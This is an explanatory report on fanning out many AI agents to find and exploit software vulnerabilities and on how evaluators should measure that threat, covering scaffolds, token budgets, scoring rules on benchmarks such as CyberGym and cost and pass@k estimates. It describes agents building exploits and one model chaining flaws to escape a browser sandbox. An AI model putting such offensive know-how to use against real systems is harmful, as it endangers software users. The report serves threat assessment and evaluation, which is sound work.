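# Running Many AI Agents at Once to Find and Exploit Software Vulnerabilities, and How to Assess the Threat

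## What changes when many agents work on one security problem

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line and acting on the results. People who look for weaknesses in software, whether to repair them or to break in through them, now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once, often as copies of one model. This is called fan-out, whether the agents work on one problem or many targets, separately or as a team. A test that gives one copy a single short attempt can underestimate how dangerous a model is, because an attacker with money can run more copies and give them more time and more attempts.

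### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that somebody can exploit or misuse, to paraphrase the definitions from the US standards agency NIST that CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, has collected. Take an online shop whose order form accepts any whole number as a quantity, including negative ones. A customer who orders one laptop at $600 and minus five pairs of headphones at $100 gets a bill for $100. The missing check is the vulnerability. The order that takes advantage of it is the exploit, which Brooklyn College's *Information Security* glossary describes as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. As long as nobody at the shop knows about the missing check, it is a zero-day. (The glossary entry in NIST's *zero day attack* covers the attack on such a flaw; researchers mostly use "zero-day" for the flaw itself.)

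Many of the software flaws studied in research on AI agents are less visible than this one. In these, a program reads or writes memory outside its proper bounds, and the right input can crash it or, in bad cases, give the sender control of it.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are word fragments. A token budget caps how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt, or run. Each attempt starts fresh and ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches the cap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most.

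A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the output. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold used at the AI company Anthropic. Each agent gets an isolated computer holding the program and its source code, a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and a different file to focus on. A final agent reads the bug reports and filters out the trivial ones. Much of a system's success can come from the scaffold rather than the model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model in a pipeline with hand-built detection rules, a library of ready-made test attacks and a crash checker, and the pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, the same model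 produced a confirmed crash for none of the nine and pointed to the right line of code for two.

The crash checker in that pipeline is a verifier, an automatic check for whether an apparent success is real. Good verifiers for memory errors have existed for years. One of them, AddressSanitizer, flags improper memory use as a program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier Anthropic model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real.

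### Three ways to spend more on the same model

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed model and a larger budget. The money can buy a longer attempt, more independent attempts, or a team.

A longer attempt gives one agent room to explore, backtrack and fix its mistakes. When AISI tested this with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence, AISI measured gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so going from 20 to 40 million tokens helped about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but took twice as many extra tokens.

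Some tasks require a large token budget for a single attempt. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the tests behind AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, a thousand attempts capped at 5 million tokens each would use up to 5 billion tokens without completing it.

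Independent attempts at the same problem help because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Two copies with the same instructions can take different routes, and one may find an idea that the other missed. The relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. How fast it rises with k depends on how much the copies differ, and they differ less than people would. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If twenty copies share a blind spot, the twentieth takes as much compute as the first but adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

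Agents working as a team can read one another's notes, so they can avoid dead ends that one of them has already explored. But bad ideas spread through the notes as easily as good ones, and a team of ten agents makes only one attempt at the problem, while the same agents working separately would make ten.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used a 27-billion-parameter model to compare longer sessions, more independent agents, and teams of agents at equal cost. On a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100, agents averaged 52.0 in six-hour sessions and only 52.7 in twelve-hour sessions. Running more six-hour agents for the same total hours and keeping the best result worked better. Teams of two agents working for six hours outperformed both approaches.

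This contrasts with AISI's results, where longer attempts helped considerably. The tasks probably explain the difference, and the models may too. An agent tuning a score can make most of its gains early and then stall, whereas an agent crossing a network must complete many steps in order. On the one security task that Wang and colleagues included, developing a web browser exploit, the best of ten teams of ten agents scored about 17% higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. Evaluators therefore need to compare the three methods on each kind of task, because testing only one does not establish the model's limit.

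### One target or many

"Running a thousand agents" can mean sending a thousand agents at one program or one agent at each of a thousand programs. The first measures how well a program would hold up against an attacker who wants that target in particular. The second measures how many victims an attacker could find in a quick sweep if they didn't much care which targets they hit.

In Anthropic's own benchmark, a sweep of about a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The model, which the company at first released only to selected partners, took complete control of the program in ten cases, all on fully patched targets. The company's two earlier models managed none. A success rate of about one in 700 should give the maintainer of any single project little reassurance, because the benchmark didn't test what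 a hundred runs at each entry point would have done.

The line between the two also depends on what counts as a target. The same researchers ran their scaffold a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. All of those runs targeted one project, but the scaffold spreads agents across files, so agents may have examined any one file only a few times.

### Why security work suits fan-out, and where it stops suiting it

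Security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) that the number of tokens a group can use, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to write exploits and break into networks. He had given agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and set them six exploitation problems of varying difficulty. With ten runs per agent, they built more than 40 distinct exploits, and one of the two models solved all six problems. QuickJS is, as Heelan notes, at least ten times smaller and simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, so the experiment doesn't establish how agents would perform against those. He attributes the agents' success to two general conditions. They could search for a solution without human help, and they had a fast, accurate, automatic way to check whether they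 had found one.

Searching code for flaws is easy to divide among agents. A large program has thousands of files, and agents can read different files at the same time. Dividing the work is less effective when a flaw has its cause in one file and its effect in another, if each agent looks only at its own portion. It fails for long chains of dependent steps, such as moving through a network where agents must get through the fourth machine before they can start on the fifth.

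An attacker also has the advantage that one working exploit can be enough, however many attempts fail, provided that the failures use up only tokens. This is the case when the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the software. On a live network, each failure gives the defenders a chance to notice. In Heelan's account, a wrong action there can get the agent detected and thrown out, and may reveal the entire operation.

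Defenders seldom have the same advantage, because they need to find all the serious flaws or reconstruct an entire intrusion. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the two kinds of work. On Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, agents succeeded more often as their budgets grew. On BOTS v1, an exercise in investigating an intrusion, runs that spent more did not reliably score higher. With only one benchmark for each kind of work, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with AISI's observation that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work.

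Some flaws are hard to check for by machine. If the online shop accepts an order for minus five headphones, nothing crashes. The program does what its code tells it to do, and only somebody who knows what a shop is for can see that anything is wrong. Many flaws in permissions and business rules are like this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used mathematics problems to measure the effect of lacking a verifier. With 100 tries per problem, a small model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 tries to 98.44%. But when the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a second model as judge, the share they got right rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods failed to pick out nearly all the extra correct answers.

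### Early history

People searched for flaws by brute repetition long before language models, using fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall similar fears when people first used fuzzers at scale. The worry was that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and the paper says the fuzzers did. Fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run them on important open-source software.

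Fuzzing also has a limit. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tested a leading Java fuzzer on 54 known vulnerabilities, once with 3 processor cores for 12 hours and once with 50 cores for 24 hours. The fuzzer exploited eight both times. Random changes to an input almost never produce, say, a valid archive file with one particular defect inside. When the team added AI agents that could read the code and work out what kind of input it expected, the total rose to 41. The agents and fuzzer could exploit seven of the vulnerabilities only by working together.

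In 2024, Brown and colleagues applied the same brute repetition to language models. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an open model fixed 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250, when the best single-try system fixed 43%. But repetition helps only when each try has at least a small chance of success. One family of models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 tries at each.

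In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (May 2025), Heelan describes a small experiment that shows the effect on a security problem. He gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a flaw he had already found by hand, and asked it 100 times to look for vulnerabilities. The model had no tools, so it was not acting as an agent. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported flaws that did not exist in about 28 others (his published tallies add up to 102, so one of them is slightly off). An older model found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and a still older one never found it. The odds are more than ten to one that a tester who asked o3 only once would have concluded that it could not find this bug. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines and asked another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but among the other answers he found a report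 of a similar flaw that nobody had known about. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50, and he had to sort them himself.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016, in which fully automatic systems attacked and defended purpose-built programs. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and added language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes a final in which seven systems ran for around 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Teams ran searches in parallel in several ways. The winning entry, from Team Atlanta, ran separate bug-finding modules that passed promising inputs to one another, while another entrant wrote 23 independent search strategies.

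The seven finalist systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 54 is a combined total, so it doesn't show how many flaws any one system found. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 more in widely used software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

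By December 2026, searches of this kind had become routine, and repair had fallen far behind. The latest count from Anthropic (2026), dated 2 November, listed 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to 680 open-source projects. The company knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities.

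## Setting up the test: system, target and budget

The score an AI agent gets on a security test depends heavily on choices the evaluator makes before the test starts. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, is a good first example because many companies have published scores on it and some have explained how they got them. *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, uses 1,507 flaws that Google's fuzzing service found in 188 software projects and that maintainers have since patched. In Level 1, the version most companies report, the agent receives the unpatched source code and a description of the flaw. It has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, which it never sees. Software can check the result without human judgment.

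### The model or the whole system?

In late August 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a score of 97% on CyberGym, nearly four points above the 93.2% that the previous leader had posted on 8 August. *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists four more purpose-built systems at around 91%. It also lists two leading models under their own names, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

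The table doesn't show how much a good system adds to a model. TrendAI's main model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both Sol and Mythos 5, so the gap of about 12 points reflects differences in both the systems and the models. The table also doesn't support TrendAI's claim that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. To isolate what its system adds, TrendAI would have to run Opus 4.6 in a plain scaffold as well. The Sol and Mythos 5 scores also depend on scaffolds, because a model without tools can't run a program, and CyberGym's own leaderboard has a column for the scaffold.

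The 97% score also reflects extensive preparation. TrendAI's system uses seven models from four developers, and about 30% of its successes involved no language model, only older methods such as fuzzing. The system draws on more than 12,500 records of earlier work and more than 15,500 starting inputs that had proved useful before, covering over 180 projects. CyberGym covers 188 projects, so some of this material may well come from the benchmark's own tasks, which TrendAI worked on over 60 rounds of development. An attacker who had studied a target for months might have similar advantages, but the score is a poor guide to how the same models would perform on a program new to them.

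NSFOCUS, another security company, tested its system under stricter rules. Its agents carried no memory from one task to the next, had four and a half hours for each, and could submit only one final answer. The system solved 93.63% of the tasks with the model GLM-5.2 and 95.02% with its successor, GLM-5.3, a gain of 21 tasks. With the system held fixed, the newer model made little difference, as TrendAI would predict, but there was little room to improve because the older model had left only 96 tasks unsolved.

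Lower down the scale, newer models made a large difference. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the best single model scored 17.9% when CyberGym appeared in June 2025. Ten months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. In between, depthfirst, which sells security software, used careful engineering to build a system that scored about 53% when other evaluations topped out at about 28%. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 50%, close to that system's score, as depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* acknowledges in an update.

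Microsoft tried to separate the two effects. Its system, MDASH, runs more than 100 specialised agents, and Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported a score of 88.45% in May with generally available models. Microsoft then rebuilt the system, kept the same models, and scored 96.5%, according to its *Beyond the benchmark* (2026). Holding the models fixed is the right design, but the second score counts any crash, including those caused by a different flaw. Microsoft did not say in its May announcement that the first score did the same, so some of the eight-point gain may come from the scoring.

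Microsoft next tried newer models on the 52 tasks that the system had failed. In three configurations, they solved 19, 21 and 23 of them, and the company projects a total of about 98% from these results. That projection is generous because it assumes that the newer models would repeat every earlier success. Microsoft also does not report retrying the old models on the 52 tasks, and they might have solved a few with fresh attempts.

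Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. The range looks much narrower among well-made scaffolds. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 78.2% in the benchmark's. Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's scaffold and 80.4% in the benchmark's, a difference within the published error margins. These aren't security tests, but they suggest that a decent plain scaffold is enough for a model to show most of its ability on short tasks, and that a bad scaffold can hide most of that ability.

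An evaluator who wants to compare models should put them all in the same scaffold, as the testing company Vals AI does with flaws newer than those in CyberGym. An evaluator who wants to know what a capable attacker could achieve should build the strongest system the budget allows and attribute the score to that system. Running a model both ways costs more but is worth doing, because a wide gap between the two results suggests that testing the next model only in the shared scaffold may underestimate it too.

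### What counts as a solved task

Microsoft's scores for a later version of MDASH vary by almost ten percentage points depending on the scoring rule. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, announced a score of 96% for the system running a small Microsoft security model together with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That figure counts a crash from any flaw. If at least one of the agent's inputs has to trigger the intended flaw, the score is 90.4%. Under a rule CyberGym introduced in July 2026, the agent must choose a single input to submit, and the score is 86.3%.

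The choice of rule therefore determines whether about 145 of the 1,507 tasks count as solved. Microsoft's launch chart showed the 96% beside scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four other entries. If the 96% is replaced with 86.3%, the lead over the best of those entries is less than one percentage point, unless their scores would also fall under the new rule.

A looser success rule can reverse a ranking. In NSFOCUS's runs, GLM-5.2 produced 69 inputs that crashed both the patched and unpatched programs, and GLM-5.3 produced 46. NSFOCUS counted these as failures. If it had counted them as successes, the older model, GLM-5.2, would have led by 1,480 tasks to 1,478.

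Which rule is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An attacker may be satisfied with any crash, whichever flaw causes it. Inputs from CyberGym's first evaluation that also crashed patched programs led Wang, Shi and colleagues to ten previously unknown flaws. But an agent that was told to trigger one flaw and triggered another by accident hasn't shown that it can hit a chosen target. The stricter rules test that ability, and the single-submission rule also tests whether the agent can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

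The number of attempts needs to appear next to the score. CyberGym's leaderboard has counted a task as solved if any listed attempt succeeds, which favours entries with several attempts per task. Tech Jack Solutions points out that sample sizes also differ, since Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on all 1,507 tasks, whereas the benchmark's original paper used a subset of 300. Even on the full set, chance alone gives a score near 84% a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between Sol and Mythos 5.

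Differences between the highest scores are even less meaningful. depthfirst found that some failures came from the benchmark itself, such as when the description, the patch and the recorded answer disagreed. The company argues that a rise from 90% to 95% may reflect tuning for the test more than real improvement.

Level 1 is also limited as a measure of threat because it gives the agent a description of the flaw, which someone looking for a zero-day would not have. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) built a successor, CyberGym-E2E, in which agents must discover a flaw, prove it and patch it. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects, by depthfirst's count.

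A model may also have read about old flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for switching from benchmarks to zero-days, which no model can have memorised. Microsoft instead ran MDASH on a practice driver it had never published, in which its staff had planted 21 flaws. MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. An unpublished target rules out memorisation, but a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers overlooked for years.

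### The Firefox test and its conditions

Anthropic's Firefox test produced one of the widest gaps between two generations of models. The researchers took 50 known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and gave each model five attempts per flaw, or 250 in all. In each attempt, the agent started with a known crash and had to turn it into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts (72.4%), and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two.

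Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists three caveats to these numbers. The agents started from crashes that others had found. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code even after an exploit works, along with other layers of defence. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself, and no one has independently replicated it.

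An agent that starts from a known crash doesn't have to search for a vulnerability. In Anthropic's sweep of open-source projects, where the agents were not given crashes, the same model took full control of a program from about one in 700 entry points. The two tests used different software and different definitions of success, so the ratio between their rates isn't meaningful. Still, 72.4% greatly overstates the chance of breaking into Firefox from scratch.

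The missing sandbox also matters, because in a real browser an exploit that works in the test harness would leave the attacker inside the sandbox, needing another flaw to get out. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandboxes, but without a count of attempts, the success rate is unknown. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of exploit writing, varies the protections on each target and measures the effect. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. With widely used defences switched on, models still succeeded at a rate described in the paper as non-trivial. Readers of a test like this can look up the result for the condition closest to the system they have to protect.

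The definition of success changes the Firefox comparison as well. *Firefox 147*, a web copy of the results from Anthropic's system card for the model, also counts partial successes, in which the agent gained some control over the program but could not run code of its choosing. Counting these, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84.0% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%, so the difference falls from 90-fold for complete exploits to about 5.5-fold. Opus 4.6 partly succeeded fairly often, and an evaluator who recorded only complete exploits would have had little warning of what the next model could do.

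The 72.4% figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of flaws that the model could exploit. The 181 successes could have come from all 50 starting crashes, or from as few as 37 if nearly every attempt at those succeeded. The difference is large for an attacker who can try each crash many times.

None of this explains the gap between the two models, which worked under the same conditions. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times, a difference too large to be luck. The test is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning a known crash into an exploit, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed against a browser in ordinary use.

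### How large a budget?

Evaluators used to have good reason to keep attempts short, because older models lost track of what they were doing and recovered badly from mistakes. A larger budget mostly led to more unproductive work. AISI and Irregular investigated whether this was still true of models released by the end of November 2025.

Each organisation ran some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. Both condensed the agent's earlier history so that it could keep working when the record grew too long for the model to read at once. Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the budget evaluators typically allow.

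Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with a limit above 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who capped runs at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't solve them. Late successes tend to come on the harder tasks, where accuracy matters most in a threat assessment.

Equal gains from each doubling mean that AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget. To illustrate the stakes, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a rise that could carry it past a threshold in a risk assessment. There are about 4.6 doublings between 2 and 50 million, so each would be worth about 5.4 points:

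success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million tokens)

On this line, the model would succeed 17% or 18% of the time at 10 million tokens. It would need about 650 million tokens, thirteen times AISI's limit, to reach 50%.

Such a line can't continue indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%, and it may flatten well before that. Outside security, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* tracked agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted their progress with a curve that rises and then levels off. An evaluator can use a logarithmic fit to judge whether doubling the budget again is worthwhile, but using it to predict success at ten times the largest budget tested would be risky.

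AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they made enough attempts to show that budgets matter but too few to estimate true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. They also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although comparing old and new models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the models matter. All the tasks were cyber tasks, and results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggest that the same growth may not hold for all software engineering. The tasks are also private, which keeps the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

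A single long attempt is affordable (AISI's average was around $10), but fifty tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $5,000 at that rate. A turn limit is a poor guide to cost. With the same cap of 1,000 turns, Irregular's average attempt cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. Readers therefore also need the limit in tokens and dollars to know what an attacker would have to spend.

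If the success rate is still rising when attempts reach the cap, the evaluator should report the measured rate as a lower bound. Recording when each success occurs adds no expense, and the evaluator can then calculate the success rate at every smaller budget from a single set of long attempts.

### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It approximates what someone would spend on average to get one success if they started again after each failure.

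In an invented example, an evaluator makes 100 attempts at one task, at a price of $1 per million tokens. Each agent runs until it succeeds or reaches the limit. The evaluator then uses the record of when each success came to work out what would have happened under four different limits.

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million tokens | 1 | $499 | $499 |
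| 10 million tokens | 8 | $980 | $123 |
| 20 million tokens | 20 | $1,840 | $92 |
| 50 million tokens | 30 | $4,040 | $135 |

At a limit of 20 million tokens per agent, for instance, the 80 failures cost $20 each, or $1,600. The 20 successes cost only $240 in total because those agents stopped early.

With a limit of 5 million tokens, almost every attempt ends before the agent can finish. Only one in 100 succeeds, so the cost of each success includes 99 failures. Raising the limit lets more agents finish, which lowers the cost per success. Beyond 20 million tokens, the cost per success rises again because most of the agents still running have made a fatal mistake or are following a hopeless idea, and the evaluator pays for all of them to continue. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 million tokens produces ten more successes for an extra $2,200, or $220 each.

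AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult challenges. They suggest finding the low point to measure capability without overspending. That works if the aim is to estimate the cost of an attack, since an attacker who can restart would give up on each attempt at around 20 million tokens and begin another. It is less reliable if the aim is to find out what the model can do at all. In the example, an evaluator who never went past the low point would report a success rate of 20%, even though the model could reach 30% with more tokens.

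The budget at which cost per success is lowest also varies by task, and on some tasks, such as AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, no model succeeds without a large budget. The evaluator should therefore test at least some tasks with budgets well above the point where cost per success appears lowest. If no attempt succeeds, cost per success is undefined, and the evaluator should instead report the amount spent without a success.

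The usefulness of cost per solved task as a measure depends on which costs it includes. TrendAI spent about $6,000 on model fees across its 60 rounds of development and solved roughly 1,460 CyberGym tasks, or about $4 per task. That figure excludes staff costs and the more than 20 years of vulnerability research behind the system's store of knowledge, so a newcomer could not get the same result for $4 a task.

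### What a report must disclose

AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped it too early. Some already do, but not consistently. NSFOCUS's report is one of the better examples, with its time limit, scoring rule and memory settings all in one table, though it publishes no token counts or costs. To let a reader judge what a score means for an attack, a report needs to give:

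- the exact version of every model in the system, and what each one does;
- the scaffold, including its tools, any hand-built parts, and the share of successes that involved no language model;
- whether agents kept any memory between tasks, and how many rounds of development the builders carried out on the same tasks;
- what each agent had at the start, such as source code, a description of the flaw, a known crash or access to the internet;
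- which software the agents faced, how the evaluator chose it, whether the flaws were public before the models' training ended, and which defences were on or off;
- the rule for success, who or what applied it, and how many answers an agent could submit;
- the number of attempts at each target and the successes for each, with the total recalculated without the easiest targets, as Anthropic did for Firefox by removing the top two bugs;
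- the limit on each attempt in tokens, turns, hours and dollars, and how many attempts were still running when they reached it;
- the success rate and cost per success at several budgets, with the token prices used and the costs left out;
- who designed and ran the test, what they stand to gain from the result, and whether anyone else has repeated it.

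## Estimating the chance of success over many attempts

For an attacker who can make a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds matters much more than the success rate of a single attempt. Evaluators can rarely run a hundred attempts at every task, so they have to estimate that chance from far fewer.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain program in one attempt, and so a 98% chance of failing. If a second agent starts afresh and its result doesn't depend on the first agent's, the chance that both fail is 98% of 98%, or about 96%. The chance that a hundred agents all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is about 13%. That leaves an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. For any success rate p and any number of attempts k:

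pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on p times k. Fifty attempts at 2% and a thousand attempts at 0.1% both give a chance of about 63%, and tripling the number of attempts raises both to about 95%. A success rate of one in a thousand therefore offers little protection against somebody who can pay for three thousand attempts, even though it looks negligible in a test report.

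Each further batch of attempts raises the chance of success by less than the one before. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the first hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A second hundred costs as much as the first and raises that chance to 98%.

### Working from ten attempts

An evaluator has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of the 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each.

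What would that result mean for an attacker with five attempts? The obvious method is to put 30% into the formula, which gives 83%. The standard method for benchmarks gives 92%. With n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, it is:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of AISI's ten attempts, and in C(7, 5) = 21 of them, all five come from the seven failures. The chance of drawing only failures is therefore 21 in 252, or about 8%, so the chance of drawing at least one success is about 92%.

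*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) credits this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many tests. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. If an evaluator repeated the ten-attempt test many times, the unbiased estimates would average 83%, while those from the obvious method would average 76%, because unlucky tests lower its estimate more than lucky ones raise it.

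The unbiased method can still be wrong in any single test. If the true rate is 30%, then 92% is too high and the obvious method happens to be right. In some other tests, the same agent succeeds only once or never, and the unbiased method's estimate of 50% or zero is too low. These errors cancel over a benchmark of several hundred tasks, but not on a single cyber range. The method also can't estimate the chance of success over more attempts than the evaluator made.

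For a single target, a range of plausible rates is more useful than either estimate. If three of ten attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts then ranges from 29% to more than 99%, so the difference between 83% and 92% hardly matters.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's rate. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, provides better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is a real improvement, because it completed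 Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never done so.

Ten attempts at this range are cheap for a serious attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token. At that price, a full-length run would cost about $425 and ten would cost $4,250, or about $1,400 for each of the three successes. The true figure may be lower, since a successful agent can stop before it reaches the limit. Time is less of an obstacle, because ten agents working in parallel need take no longer than the slowest of them, and Bowley reports that the best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours.

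### What a series of failures leaves open

If an agent fails all ten of its attempts, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@k of zero for every k up to ten, but the agent may still have a substantial chance of success on each attempt. An evaluator can work out how large that chance could plausibly be by finding the highest success rate at which ten straight failures would still happen 5% of the time, which is about 26%.

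After 300 failures in a row, the highest plausible rate is about 1%. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker with 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 63% chance of success. The general rule for n failures, again at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible pass@k = 1 − 0.05^(k ÷ n)

If k equals n, the result is always 95%. An evaluator who has watched an agent fail 50 times therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that it would succeed at least once in the next 50. To bring the highest plausible chance over 100 attempts down to 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 consecutive failures. At $85 per run, those attempts would cost about half a million dollars for one target and one model.

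These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. An evaluator can narrow the range at a reasonable cost by looking at how far the failed attempts got. AISI could see models getting further through The Last Ones before any model had completed it. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and reached step 22 in its best run, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps.

Progress of this kind can come shortly before a sudden rise in complete successes. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps would complete the whole chain about 3% of the time, while an agent with a 96% chance per step would complete it about 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, but it shows how one model can fail ten times and the next model can succeed three times.

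Partial progress also helps to judge cheap models. AISI estimates that a full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone with the hardware can run without the developer's controls), costs $1.19. An attacker could buy about 71 of these runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. When success rates are low, the cheap model is the better buy if its success rate is more than one seventy-first of the expensive model's. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the strongest models even then. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a one in 10,000 chance of completing all 32 steps, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be less than 1%.

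### When some targets are harder than others

So far p has referred to one target. Most published success rates are averages over many targets, which can't be used in the formula in the same way.

Two collections of programs can both average a 10% success rate with one attempt per program. In the first, each attempt has a 20% chance of success against half the programs and no chance against the other half. In the second, each attempt has a 10% chance against every program. The table shows the share of programs in each collection that are exploited at least once as the number of attempts grows.

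| Attempts per program | Half at 20%, half at zero | All at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 20 | 49% | 88% |
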